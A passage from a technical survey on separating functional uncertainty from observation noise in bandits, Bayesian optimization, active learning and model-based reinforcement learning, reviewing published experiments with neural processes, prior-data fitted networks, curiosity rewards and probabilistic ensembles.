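The confidence bound here is two standard deviations above the mean, and improvement is measured from 1.0, the better of the two predicted means. Both rules select A when computed with total variance and B when computed with functional variance.

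With total variance, the bound for A stays near 3 however often the agent measures it, so the agent never tries B. B has a 35% chance of being the better option, and never trying it lowers the reward by 0.12 per round on average. In Thompson sampling, using total variance causes too much exploration instead. An agent that draws noisy rewards would still select B in 42% of rounds after learning that f is exactly 1.0 at A and 0.8 at B.

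### A benchmark with almost no noise

Researchers often tested neural processes on the wheel bandit, which Riquelme and colleagues introduced in 2018. In each round, the agent receives a position inside a circle of radius 1 and chooses among five actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except when the position is outside an inner circle of radius δ, where one of them, determined by the quadrant, gives about 50.

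Nguyen and Grover trained each model on wheels with random values of δ, then ran it 50 times per setting, for 2,000 rounds each time, using an upper confidence bound to choose actions. The scores are cumulative regret as a percentage of the regret from random play, so lower is better.

| Model | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.999 | Average of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | 4.1 | 8.0 | 93.2 | 29.7 |
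| Latent neural process | 1.6 | 4.2 | 62.7 | 19.2 |
| Attentive latent neural process | 1.6 | 5.4 | 73.4 | 21.9 |
| Diagonal transformer (TNP-D) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Full-covariance transformer (TNP-ND) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 5.1 |
| Autoregressive transformer (TNP-A) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The diagonal transformer did far better than both the latent and the conditional neural process, although it has no latent variable and predicts each reward independently. On average, it also did slightly better than the two transformers that model correlations. The latent neural process did better than the conditional one, but given the diagonal transformer's results, that may not be because it represents functional uncertainty.

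This benchmark can't test whether separating noise from functional uncertainty helps, because its noise is too small. The noise standard deviation is no more than about 0.11. If a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 50, its functional variance is 600, at least 50,000 times the noise variance. Total and functional variance are practically equal, so a confidence bound gives the same result with either.

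The wheel also requires less exploration than it seems to. The wheels differ only in δ, so δ is all an agent has to learn about a new one. Trying the action for the current quadrant loses 0.2 inside the inner circle and gains almost 49 outside it, so it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being outside exceeds 0.4%. An agent that predicts mean rewards accurately would then try it without any bonus for uncertainty.

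At δ = 0.999, only about four of the 2,000 positions would fall outside the inner circle if they were spread evenly. An agent that always took action 1 would score about 41 at this setting, which is better than both the conditional and the latent neural process. The wheel results therefore mostly reflect how well each model learned the shape of the reward function.

Nguyen and Grover also tested the models on Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to an expensive function, in which a model's predictions determine where to evaluate next. The transformers found better inputs than the earlier neural processes on periodic functions, even though they had scored worse at predicting such functions. Nguyen and Grover describe no observation noise in these tasks either. They concluded that regression scores may not be enough for choosing a model for sequential decisions, and named "a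 clean separation of functional and point uncertainties", as in Gaussian processes, as a goal for future work.

### Rollouts in a two-armed bandit

Mittal and colleagues designed a bandit in which the noise does matter. Each arm's true mean comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. For arm C, the standard deviation is 0.5 for both the true mean and the reward noise. For arm D, it is 0.9 for the true mean and 0.1 for the noise. They trained one transformer per arm on sequences of rewards and used Thompson sampling for 100 rounds, repeating the experiment for 1,000 random pairs of arms.

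The one-step agent drew a single simulated reward from each arm and chose the arm with the higher one. The multi-step agent drew 100 rewards from each arm in a rollout and compared the averages. The rollouts reduced regret by up to 60%.

We can calculate how much of the one-step agent's regret has nothing to do with learning. Even if it already knew both means exactly, the noise in its draws would make it choose the worse arm in some rounds. The resulting regret would average about 4.3 over 100 rounds, compared with about 41 for random choice. Averaging 100 draws lowers the regret from this noise to about 0.05. Mittal and colleagues had also proved that such regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the percentage by which averaging reduces regret should rise in longer runs.

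The saving requires more computation. A full run needs about 20,000 simulated rewards, while the one-step agent needs 200. Mittal and colleagues also trained the transformers on the same process that generated the test problems, so the result does not show how rollouts perform when the learned prior is wrong.

### Querying noisy and quiet clusters

In active learning, the agent chooses which inputs to label, and its goal is accurate prediction rather than a high reward. Mittal and colleagues generated inputs in 100 clusters. Function values were highly correlated within a cluster and almost unrelated across clusters. Some clusters had high noise and others low noise. The agent could request 50 labels, so it could visit at most half of the clusters.

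Both versions queried the input with the highest estimated variance. The one-step version used the variance of single simulated outcomes, which includes observation noise. The multi-step version ran 20 rollouts of 20 outcomes each at every candidate input and used the variance of the 20 rollout averages. The multi-step version reached the same prediction loss as the one-step version with about a tenth of the labels.

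A single label removes nearly all the functional uncertainty in a low-noise cluster, and both versions then sample elsewhere. In a noisy cluster, the one-step score can't fall below the noise variance, so the version that uses it keeps sampling noisy clusters even when another label would add little information. Because Mittal and colleagues chose a design that requires separating functional uncertainty from observation noise, the tenfold saving is closer to a best case than a typical one.

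The short rollouts also left some of the noise in the score. An average of 20 outcomes retains a twentieth of the noise variance. If the noise variance is 1, a cluster whose function the agent knows perfectly still scores 0.05, more than an unexplored low-noise cluster with a functional variance of 0.04. With only 20 rollouts, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 32%.

### Generating the missing rewards

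Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend rollouts to problems in which each round comes with its own information, such as the features of a website visitor. They treat the agent's uncertainty as a table with missing entries. The table has a row for every round and a column for every action, and the agent has seen one entry in each past row. In each round, the algorithm takes three steps:

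1. A sequence model fills in all the missing entries with simulated outcomes, including those for future rounds.
2. The agent fits a decision policy to the completed table, as if the data were real.
3. It takes the action that this policy recommends for the current visitor.

The noise in individual outcomes largely cancels when the agent fits the policy. If an action succeeds half the time, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average of 500 outcomes has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so the differences between completed tables mainly reflect functional uncertainty.

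Zhang and colleagues prove that the average regret per round is at most

√(|A| H / (2T)) + √(2 (ℓ(p) − ℓ(p*)))

where |A| is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and H is the entropy of the actions that the best-fitting policy would take. The second term depends on the expected log loss ℓ of the learned model p compared with that of the true process p*. The model need not be exchangeable or correspond to any Bayesian posterior. Its accuracy is all that matters.

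The bound is demanding because ℓ sums the loss over the whole table. With ten actions and 500 rounds, the table has 5,000 entries. To keep the second term below 0.1, the excess loss must be under 0.005 nats in total, or an average of a millionth of a nat per entry. The second term doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows.

They ran two experiments of this size with outcomes of 0 or 1. One used simulated data from a logistic model. The other imitated news recommendation, with real headlines, five features per user and clicks as outcomes. Across 500 tasks in each setting, the method had clearly lower regret than three alternatives that used the same sequence model: always taking the action with the highest predicted reward, taking that action in 90% of rounds and acting at random in the rest, and choosing actions with probabilities that rise with their predicted rewards.

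The results show that rollouts explore better than simple rules, but none of these alternatives used the total predictive variance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from excluding noise. Two other baselines, linear versions of Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound, also lacked the training on earlier tasks.

### Joint predictions in a larger bandit

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), by DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team, added epinets to the Neural Testbed's comparison of methods on a bandit with 1,000 actions. A random neural network determined each action's chance of giving a reward of 1 instead of 0. The agents used Thompson sampling for 50,000 rounds, and the team averaged the results over 30 random seeds.

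Epinets, small networks that add an index-dependent output to a base network, had the lowest regret and needed orders of magnitude less computation than large ensembles. The team then compared bandit performance with prediction scores and found the same pattern as in the original tests. The correlation between the two was 0.73 (90% interval 0.65 to 0.81) when the scores were for predictions of ten outcomes together, and −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21) when they were for predictions of single outcomes.

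The second correlation is hard to interpret because, after tuning, most of the methods were statistically indistinguishable on single outcomes, and a score that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. The result shows that joint predictions distinguish between methods whose marginal predictions are equally good, but marginal accuracy may still be important. In the wheel bandit, the quality of the fit seems to have mattered most.

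### Tuning machine-learning models

Bergna and colleagues tested separating functional uncertainty from observation noise in prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) on a practical problem. They used Bayesian optimization to choose the settings of other machine-learning models, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. They tuned the tree-based methods LightGBM and XGBoost on three datasets, which made up six of the eight tasks, and a random forest and a support vector machine in the other two. They evaluated 100 settings in each run and repeated each task with up to ten random seeds. They measured simple regret, the gap between the best setting found and the best possible one.

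All the tasks were noisy because each evaluation split the data at random into training and validation parts. In the six LightGBM and XGBoost tasks, Bergna and colleagues also added noise with standard deviation

0.02 + c · max(0, (0.65 − s)/0.35)

where s is the share of training rows that each tree uses, and c is 0.12 for LightGBM and 0.15 for XGBoost. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 when s is 0.65 or more, and 0.14 or 0.17 at the lowest value, 0.3. A rule based on total variance therefore has a reason to keep testing low values of s. This design also suits the decoupled PFN, since the noise depends on one input, as it does in most of the network's synthetic training tasks.

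In the main comparison, the decoupled networks computed the logarithm of expected improvement from their functional variance. Matched networks, fine-tuned on the same synthetic tasks but only on noisy outcomes, had to compute it from the total variance. When both started from the tabular network TabICL, the decoupled version had an average rank of 2.50 among eight methods and the matched version 3.62. TPE, a widely used tuning method, averaged 3.88, and two Gaussian process methods averaged 5.25 and 5.88.

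The results on individual tasks are less clear. The decoupled version had lower average regret on five of the eight tasks with TabICL and on four with TabPFN. If the two versions were equally good, it would do better in at least nine of the 16 comparisons about 40% of the time. Most differences were smaller than one standard deviation across seeds, and none reached two standard errors if we treat the seeds as independent. The largest relative gain was on the random forest task, where regret fell from 1.50 to 1.06.

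A wider comparison covers 22 combinations of model and rule. The numbers are average ranks over the eight tasks, so lower is better.

| Network and rule | Decoupled network, functional variance | Decoupled network, total variance | Matched network, total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL, log expected improvement | 7.00 | not tested | 9.25 |
| TabICL, Thompson sampling | 8.00 | 8.88 | 12.88 |
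| TabICL, confidence bound | 11.38 | 13.50 | 9.00 |
| TabPFN, log expected improvement | 13.38 | not tested | 11.88 |
| TabPFN, Thompson sampling | 12.50 | not tested | 10.38 |
| TabPFN, confidence bound | 12.00 | not tested | 9.38 |

The middle column gives the cleanest test because only the variance changes. Functional variance ranked better with both rules, by 0.9 and 2.1 places. But the matched network ranked better than the decoupled one in four of the six rows, including all three for TabPFN. Random search ranked 13.62, only slightly worse than the decoupled TabPFN with log expected improvement.

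One possible explanation is that the decoupled network separates the uncertainties but predicts the mean slightly less well, which could cancel the benefit of a better variance. In a separate regression test, the decoupled TabPFN had a slightly larger error than its matched version on all five datasets, although the differences were within the variation between runs.

The form of the acquisition rule mattered more than the choice of variance. With the same decoupled TabICL network and the same functional variance, ordinary expected improvement ranked 12.75, nearly six places behind the logarithmic version. The Thompson sampling in these tests was only approximate, because the agent drew a value for each candidate independently instead of drawing one coherent function. Among 1,000 candidates with equal means and variances, the lowest independent draw is on average 3.2 standard deviations below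 the mean, so the method resembles a confidence bound with a large multiplier.

### Smooth test functions

Bergna and colleagues repeated the comparison on five standard test functions with two to six inputs. The decoupled TabPFN had the best average rank among the eight main methods, 2.60, but the matched version was close behind at 2.80. For TabICL, the decoupled version ranked 3.60 and the matched version 4.60. A standard Gaussian process method ranked 3.50.

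Only one of the five functions, a version of the Ackley function, had observation noise, so excluding noise from the uncertainty estimate could help only there. On that function, the decoupled TabPFN ended with an average regret of 0.077 and the matched version with 0.037, while both versions of TabICL had a regret of 0.108. The decoupled models' small advantage in average rank therefore came from the noiseless functions, where functional and total variance should coincide. This suggests that the advantage reflects differences between the fine-tuned networks.

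Within the decoupled TabICL network, however, functional variance again ranked better than total variance. Among the 22 combinations, functional variance ranked 12.60 and total variance 13.60 with Thompson sampling, and they ranked 11.00 and 13.80 with the confidence bound. All four were well behind log expected improvement, which ranked 4.40. Bergna and colleagues attribute that gap to how thoroughly each method searched for the input with the best score.

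### Choosing labels in real tables

Bergna and colleagues ran active-learning experiments on five real datasets. Each run started with 1,024 labelled rows and added 1,024 more, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. At each step, the agent chose the row with the highest variance. Across the two networks, choosing by functional variance gave a lower final error than choosing by the matched network's total variance in seven of ten comparisons.

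These gains were small. The next table shows the final root-mean-square error for TabICL and includes three other ways of choosing rows. The mutual-information rule estimates how much a row's label would reveal about the function at that row. The target-aware rule estimates how much the label would reveal about a sample of the test inputs.

| Dataset | Random | Total variance | Functional variance | Mutual information | Target-aware |
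|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.479 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.0787 | 0.0805 | 0.0796 | 0.0790 | 0.0784 |
| New York taxi trips | 3.359 | 3.130 | 3.128 | 3.121 | 3.279 |
| Airline delays | 1.912 | 1.904 | 1.905 | 1.904 | 1.906 |
| Song release years | 9.393 | 9.413 | 9.415 | 9.369 | 9.427 |

The difference between functional and total variance was at most about 1%. Both reduced the error by about 7% compared with random choice on the taxi data, but did worse than random on the robot arm and song data.

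High functional variance means that the model's estimate at an input is uncertain, but it doesn't show whether that input resembles the ones the model will have to predict. In a Gaussian process, the variance is highest far from the data, so a rule that picks the input with the highest variance tends to choose unusual rows. This may be why the target-aware rule was best on two datasets, although it did much worse than the variance rules on the taxi data. The large starting set of 1,024 labels also leaves less to gain, because it has already removed much of the functional uncertainty that a better rule could target.

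### Rules that use the noise level

An agent that has separated the noise should not simply ignore it, because noise determines how much a measurement can teach. Suppose two inputs both have a functional variance of 0.25, with noise variances of 1 and 0.01. One reading lowers the functional variance by 0.05 at the noisy input and by 0.24 at the quiet one. A rule based on functional variance alone scores them equally. For normal distributions, the mutual information between a reading and the function value is

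½ ln(1 + functional variance / noise variance)

which gives 0.11 nats for the noisy input and 1.63 for the quiet one.

**Information-directed sampling**, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs such information against expected regret. It selects the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. The original rule measures information about which action is best, and a simpler version uses the formula above.

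In the example at the start of this section, the expected regret is 0.12 for option A and 0.32 for option B. A reading gives 0.005 nats of information at A and 1.63 at B. The ratios of squared regret to information are 2.8 and 0.06, so an agent that has to pick a single action picks B. If the noise standard deviation at B were 5 instead of 0.1, a reading there would also give 0.005 nats, the ratio for B would be about 20, and the agent would pick A.

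A confidence bound based on functional variance would still pick B, because it does not depend on the noise in the next reading. Lowering the functional standard deviation at B from 0.5 to 0.1 takes one reading in the original example and 2,400 in the noisy one. The noisy option isn't worth investigating unless the agent has thousands of rounds left.

**Heteroscedastic Gaussian processes.** These rules need an estimate of the noise at each input. The formula for a Gaussian process's functional variance includes the noise as σ²I, which gives every measurement the same noise variance. A heteroscedastic Gaussian process replaces σ²I with a diagonal matrix that holds a separate noise variance for each measurement. Kersting and colleagues used a second Gaussian process to predict the noise level from the input, in a 2007 paper cited by Bergna and colleagues.

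That level is hard to estimate without repeated measurements. Even if f were known exactly, the squared error of one reading would estimate the noise variance with a standard error of 141% of its true value. The second Gaussian process therefore has to pool readings from neighbouring inputs. This works if the noise level changes smoothly, but it blurs sudden jumps. Ten repeats at one input reduce the standard error to 47%.

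The variational latent Gaussian process that did well in Wizgall and colleagues' tests is a method of this kind. Bergna and colleagues did not list a heteroscedastic Gaussian process as a baseline, so their experiments do not show whether a decoupled PFN improves on one. They did include a version of Gaussian process Thompson sampling labelled epistemic, which ranked 11.38 on the tuning tasks, compared with 14.62 for the ordinary version.

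Noise also affects the best value so far, which expected improvement uses as its reference point. If an agent takes 100 readings at equally good inputs with a noise standard deviation of 1, the highest reading will be about 2.5 above the true value. Using that reading as the reference will make the agent underestimate every possible improvement. Bergna and colleagues avoided this problem in both their decoupled and matched networks by using the best predicted mean among the inputs already tested.

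### Recalibration in Bayesian optimization

The simplest way to recalibrate a model is to multiply all its predicted standard deviations by one factor, chosen on held-out measurements. In Bayesian optimization with a confidence bound, this has the same effect as changing the bound's multiplier. Bergna and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to this multiplier may explain why, with the decoupled TabICL, the confidence bound ranked below log expected improvement and Thompson sampling on the tuning tasks.

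Recalibration corrects the functional variance directly when the measurements have no noise, but with noisy measurements it corrects the sum of the functional and noise variances. Suppose a model gives a functional variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, while the correct values are 0.25 and 1. The total should be 1.25 instead of 1.01, so recalibration multiplies both variances by about 1.24. The functional standard deviation rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, while the correct value is 0.5. The prediction intervals for new readings are now correct, but the agent still explores far too little.

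To recalibrate the functional part, the modeller needs data with less noise. For example, averaging 100 repeated readings reduces the noise variance to 0.01. In the case above, the mean squared error of the prediction against such an average would be 0.26, while the model would predict 0.02. This gap would reveal the mistake, but 100 evaluations at one input may use the entire budget of an optimization run.

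The measurements from the run itself are a poor substitute. The agent chose which inputs to measure because their scores were high, so the measurements over-represent places where the prediction was too optimistic. There are also few measurements early on, and with 20 independent errors, the estimated factor for the standard deviation has a standard error of about 16%.

### When the total variance is good enough

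Total variance works well if the noise is small compared with the functional variance at every input the agent might choose. This holds for deterministic computer simulations and for the wheel bandit. Any well-calibrated model can then be used, and it is more useful to improve the mean prediction and the search for the best-scoring input than to separate functional variance from noise.

If the noise is large but the same everywhere, the effect of including it in the uncertainty estimate depends on the selection rule. An active learner that picks the input with the highest variance makes the same choice with or without the noise, because adding a constant does not change the order. A confidence bound does change, because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation, rather than the variance, to the predicted mean. With functional standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 and a noise standard deviation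 of 1 at both inputs, the total standard deviations are 1.005 and 1.118. The less familiar input's advantage in a two-standard-deviation bound falls from 0.8 to 0.23, so the agent explores less. A larger multiplier can partly compensate. Constant noise still harms Thompson sampling, because the extra randomness never goes away.

Separating functional uncertainty from observation noise helps most when the noise differs greatly between inputs and the agent can measure only a few of them. The active-learning test of Mittal and colleagues met both conditions, and the saving was tenfold. The tuning tasks of Bergna and colleagues also had strongly varying noise, but they involved only two to four settings and allowed 100 evaluations, so the agent could recover from some wasted measurements. The benefit in these tasks was hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

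The estimated split must also be accurate enough to change the decision. In the opening example, an agent using functional variance selects B because A's bound is only 1.2. If the model wrongly counts more than 15% of A's noise variance as functional, A's bound exceeds 1.8 and the agent selects A, as it would using total variance.

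## Experiments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the current reward and what the agent learns, as in a bandit, but it also changes the state from which the agent acts next. Many agents learn a dynamics model, a regression model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They plan by simulating sequences of actions in this model, so each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction.

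Over a long plan, functional uncertainty grows faster than noise. Suppose a cart moves by w + ε at each step, where w is an unknown constant and ε is fresh noise, each with variance 0.01. The noise partly cancels over many steps, but an error in the estimate of w shifts the predicted position in the same direction at every step.

| Steps | Variance of position from noise | Variance from w | Variance from w if redrawn at each step |
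|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.3 |

A simulation therefore has to use the same plausible function for the whole rollout. The last column shows how much uncertainty the simulation loses by drawing a new function at every step.

Even small errors can make a plan's predicted value unreliable. Wang and van Hoof (2021), in *Model-based Meta Reinforcement Learning using Graph Structured Surrogate Models*, bound the gap between a policy's predicted and true return by

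2εR / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the average error in the transition probabilities, R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the return cannot exceed 100, and an error of only 0.001 allows a gap of up to 20.

The planner also favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. If it compares 128 plans that are actually equally good, and the predicted returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction will be too high by about 2.6 on average. An agent will discover the error if it carries out the plan, but not if it learns only from simulated experience.

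### The noisy TV

When rewards are rare, an agent acting at random may never find one. A common remedy is to add a curiosity reward, such as the error in the agent's prediction of what it will see next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including Atari games. With one image encoding, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games.

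These games contain little randomness. To show the effect of randomness, Burda and colleagues used a 3D maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently after long training.

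The agent keeps watching the TV because learning does not remove the noise from its prediction error. In the weighing example, the agent's reward from the scale would always average at least 1, the noise variance. A noiseless object with a functional variance of 0.25 would give a smaller reward, even though the agent could still learn about it. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem without any true randomness.

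One early proposal was to predict only the parts of the scene that matter to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind, which an agent might watch forever if it had to predict every pixel. Its method learns image features by predicting which action the agent took between two frames, so the features tend to exclude the leaves' motion. But this does not help with the TV, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

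### Paying only for what can be learned

Disagreement within an ensemble measures functional uncertainty more directly. If several networks learn to predict the TV, they converge on the same average picture, so a reward for their disagreement fades, though it can fade slowly. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 100, the functional variance is still 0.5 after 100 observations. An agent that seeks functional variance alone would keep watching, even though another observation would provide only about 0.0025 nats of information. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends expected information gain instead of total predictive entropy when noise varies between states.

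**Subtracting the noise.** Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a single network that predicts a mean and a variance for each pixel of the next observation. The reward for each pixel is

squared error − η × predicted variance

One set of experiments tested the subtraction in grid worlds with four and six rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The random values greatly reduced the number of places that an agent driven by prediction error visited, but hardly affected the agent with the subtraction. In Mario and Space Invaders, the subtraction gave the best results when one action showed random photographs. Without the photographs, two other curiosity methods did better.

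The same paper found a natural noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves the maze and returns, the banks move at random. An agent driven by prediction error kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, which explodes at unpredictable times. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. With the subtraction, the agent explored more and scored less, so game scores can be a misleading measure of exploration.

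The subtraction does not cleanly isolate functional uncertainty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train the network on the Gaussian loss with its logarithmic term multiplied by a constant λ. The best predicted variance is then the mean squared error divided by λ, and this error includes any error in the fitted function. With λ = η = 1, a fully trained variance output would cancel the entire reward on average, even where the function was still wrong. The reward for learning therefore lasts only while the variance output lags behind the errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2 in the two video games, which penalizes the agent for familiar noisy transitions. In the grid worlds, they set λ to 0.1 and replaced negative rewards with zero. They also warn that the variance estimate may be unreliable at unfamiliar inputs, which a curious agent seeks out.

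**Learning progress.** Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that agents should earn rewards for improving their predictions. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* still knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this in 2017. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do so with a second network, which learns how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

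expected log error before the update − log error after it

In one test, a car explored a space of positions and velocities divided into 100 cells. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the percentage of cells visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
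| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage. It did better than disagreement under noise, but the difference was small compared with the 14.6-point spread between its own runs. Disagreement was clearly better without noise. Subtracting the noise did badly even in the noise-free setting, which fits the explanation that the variance output absorbs errors in the function.

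Learning progress has a clearer advantage in experiments with images. In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, it visited 7.6% more states than the next-best method, averaged across noisy and noiseless versions. Hou and colleagues also found that its score in Space Invaders fell by only 3.9% when idle actions produced random photographs, while the method that scored best on the ordinary game lost its entire score.

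One reason may be that images make progress easier to measure. A tenth weighing lowers the expected log squared error by 0.008, but the log squared error of a single reading has a standard deviation of 2.2. An image from the maze contains 57,600 numbers, and if their errors were independent, the log of their mean squared error would have a standard deviation of only 0.006. Each of the car's observations contains only two numbers, so its reward was much noisier.

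In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) start from the total improvement in prediction error over everything the agent has seen. They show that, without discounting, the sum of these improvements reduces to a reward at each step equal to the current error minus the error that would remain after training. A second network, the critic, estimates this remaining error. Schmidhuber's original reward for prediction error is the special case in which the remaining error is assumed to be zero.

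The critic learns from the model's error on each transition just after the model has trained on it, so its noise estimate is too low. In the weighing example, the expected squared error on the tenth reading is 1.1 before the update and 0.91 after it, while the true noise variance is 1. The reward is therefore 0.19 (1.1 − 0.91) instead of 0.1. The reward still fades to zero with more data, so the agent eventually leaves the TV. In a grid world with both learnable and random transitions, this reward produced a more accurate model than rewards based on prediction error, visit counts or the error in predicting a fixed random network. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles to compare only rewards that need a single dynamics model.

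### Exploring several steps ahead

Even a perfect reward for functional uncertainty has to influence earlier actions, because an agent may need to cross familiar ground to reach an unfamiliar place. O'Donoghue achieves this with a utility function that favours functional uncertainty. If an action's long-term value has a normal distribution with mean m and functional variance v, its score is

m + v/(2τ)

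where τ controls how strongly the agent explores. For independent quantities these scores add, so the agent can pass them back from later states to earlier ones just as it does ordinary values.

The resulting regret grows at most in proportion to L^(3/2) √(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, episodes of L steps and T total steps. This is within a factor of L of the best possible rate. The guarantee requires a known prior and a finite set of states, so it does not cover neural networks that learn from images.

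In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) consider networks that predict long-term reward directly, without a dynamics model. They argue that an agent that samples from its functional uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from the noise, and report evidence that suitably modified networks can achieve this. They also point out that dropout and ensembles do not guarantee that their uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

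### Planning with probabilistic ensembles

A probabilistic ensemble is a deep ensemble that predicts the next state. The average of its members' variances represents noise, and the spread of their means represents functional uncertainty. Chua and colleagues introduced PETS in 2018, which uses a probabilistic ensemble to simulate many possible futures for each candidate plan and picks the plan with the highest average reward. PETS represents both kinds of uncertainty but treats them the same way when choosing a plan.

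Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, add two terms to the cost of a plan. One is a penalty for the predicted noise, and the other is a bonus for disagreement:

cost + w₁ × Σ (noise standard deviation) − w₂ × Σ (disagreement)

The sums run over the steps of the plan. Disagreement is the square root of the variance of the predicted means plus the variance of the predicted noise levels, so the bonus also covers uncertainty about the noise.

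The separate term for disagreement is useful because the simulated futures switch randomly between ensemble members at each step. In the cart example, this switching would give a functional variance of 0.3 after 30 steps, when the correct variance is 9. Adding up the disagreement over the 30 steps gives the correct standard deviation, 30 × 0.1 = 3.

The main test, BridgeMaze, has three bridges over lava. The upper bridge is long but has walls, the lower one is shorter but has no walls, and the middle one is the shortest but has random gusts of wind. Without an exploration bonus, the planner found the route over the lower bridge and stopped exploring. With a bonus weight of 0.05, it also explored the rest of the maze. The bonus has to exclude noise, or the wind would keep drawing the agent to the middle bridge.

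Vlastelica and colleagues then used the model from an exploratory run to compare planners. PETS reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. With the best noise penalty, the success rate was 96%. A very large penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly. Both planners used the same model, so the improvement came from the planning.

A planner that minimized expected cost exactly would avoid a fall with a high enough cost without needing a noise penalty. But PETS estimates expected cost from a limited number of simulated futures. If a crossing fails 10% of the time and PETS simulates it ten times, there is about a 35% chance that none of the simulations fail. Because PETS looks for the plan with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to pick crossings that happened to succeed in simulation. The predicted noise variance indicates the risk even when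 no simulated crossing fails.

The other tasks give less evidence about the split between functional uncertainty and noise. In a simulation of a running robot with noise at high speeds, where the models were learned from scratch, the noise penalty led to higher returns sooner. A simulated arm that had to move a box learned to slide it across the table through a noisy region instead of lifting it, and dropped it in fewer than 20 of 100 runs. But this task and a fourth one, with a four-legged robot, used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned models. These two tasks therefore had no functional uncertainty and tested only the avoidance of noise.

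### Separate weights for ignorance and noise

Depeweg and colleagues tested their Bayesian network with latent inputs in both active learning and control. In active learning, they compared choosing data by the mutual information with the weights, which is the epistemic part of the entropy, with choosing data by total entropy. There were three problems:

- **Varying noise.** The outcome is 7 sin(x) plus noise with standard deviation 3|cos(x/2)|. The initial 750 inputs form three clusters with few points between them.
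- **Two peaks.** The outcome follows one of two curves with equal probability.
- **Wet-chicken.** The model predicts an agent's next position in a square area from its position and action. An agent that passes the upper edge returns to the bottom.

The table shows the log-likelihood of test data after 150 rounds of data collection, averaged over five repetitions. Higher is better.

| Problem | Epistemic part | Total entropy | Gaussian process, total entropy |
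|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Two peaks | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

The methods in the first two columns use the same kind of network, so comparing them isolates the effect of the split. The split helped in the problem with varying noise and in wet-chicken. In the problem with two peaks, total and epistemic uncertainty both rose towards the region with few data, so using either one led to similar choices. The Gaussian process assumed constant normal noise, which none of these problems has, and this may explain most of its low scores.

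The wet-chicken results also show that epistemic uncertainty depends on more than the amount of data. The data were scarcest near the bottom right corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest near the top right, where the sudden return to the bottom makes the dynamics harder to learn.

In the control experiments, Depeweg and colleagues trained a policy entirely inside a model learned from a fixed set of past data. Besides the expected cost, the policy had to minimize a risk term, summed over the steps:

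√(β² × epistemic variance of the cost + γ² × noise variance of the cost)

The usual approach sets β = γ and penalizes total variance. Suppose one policy has an epistemic variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.01 at each step, and another has these two values swapped. With β = γ = 1, both have a per-step risk of 0.51. With γ = 0, their per-step risks are 0.5 and 0.1.

If the true dynamics are a random draw from the model's posterior, the variance of the epistemic term equals the expected squared difference between the predicted average cost and the true one. Depeweg and colleagues call this difference model bias, and they could measure it by running each policy in the true simulator.

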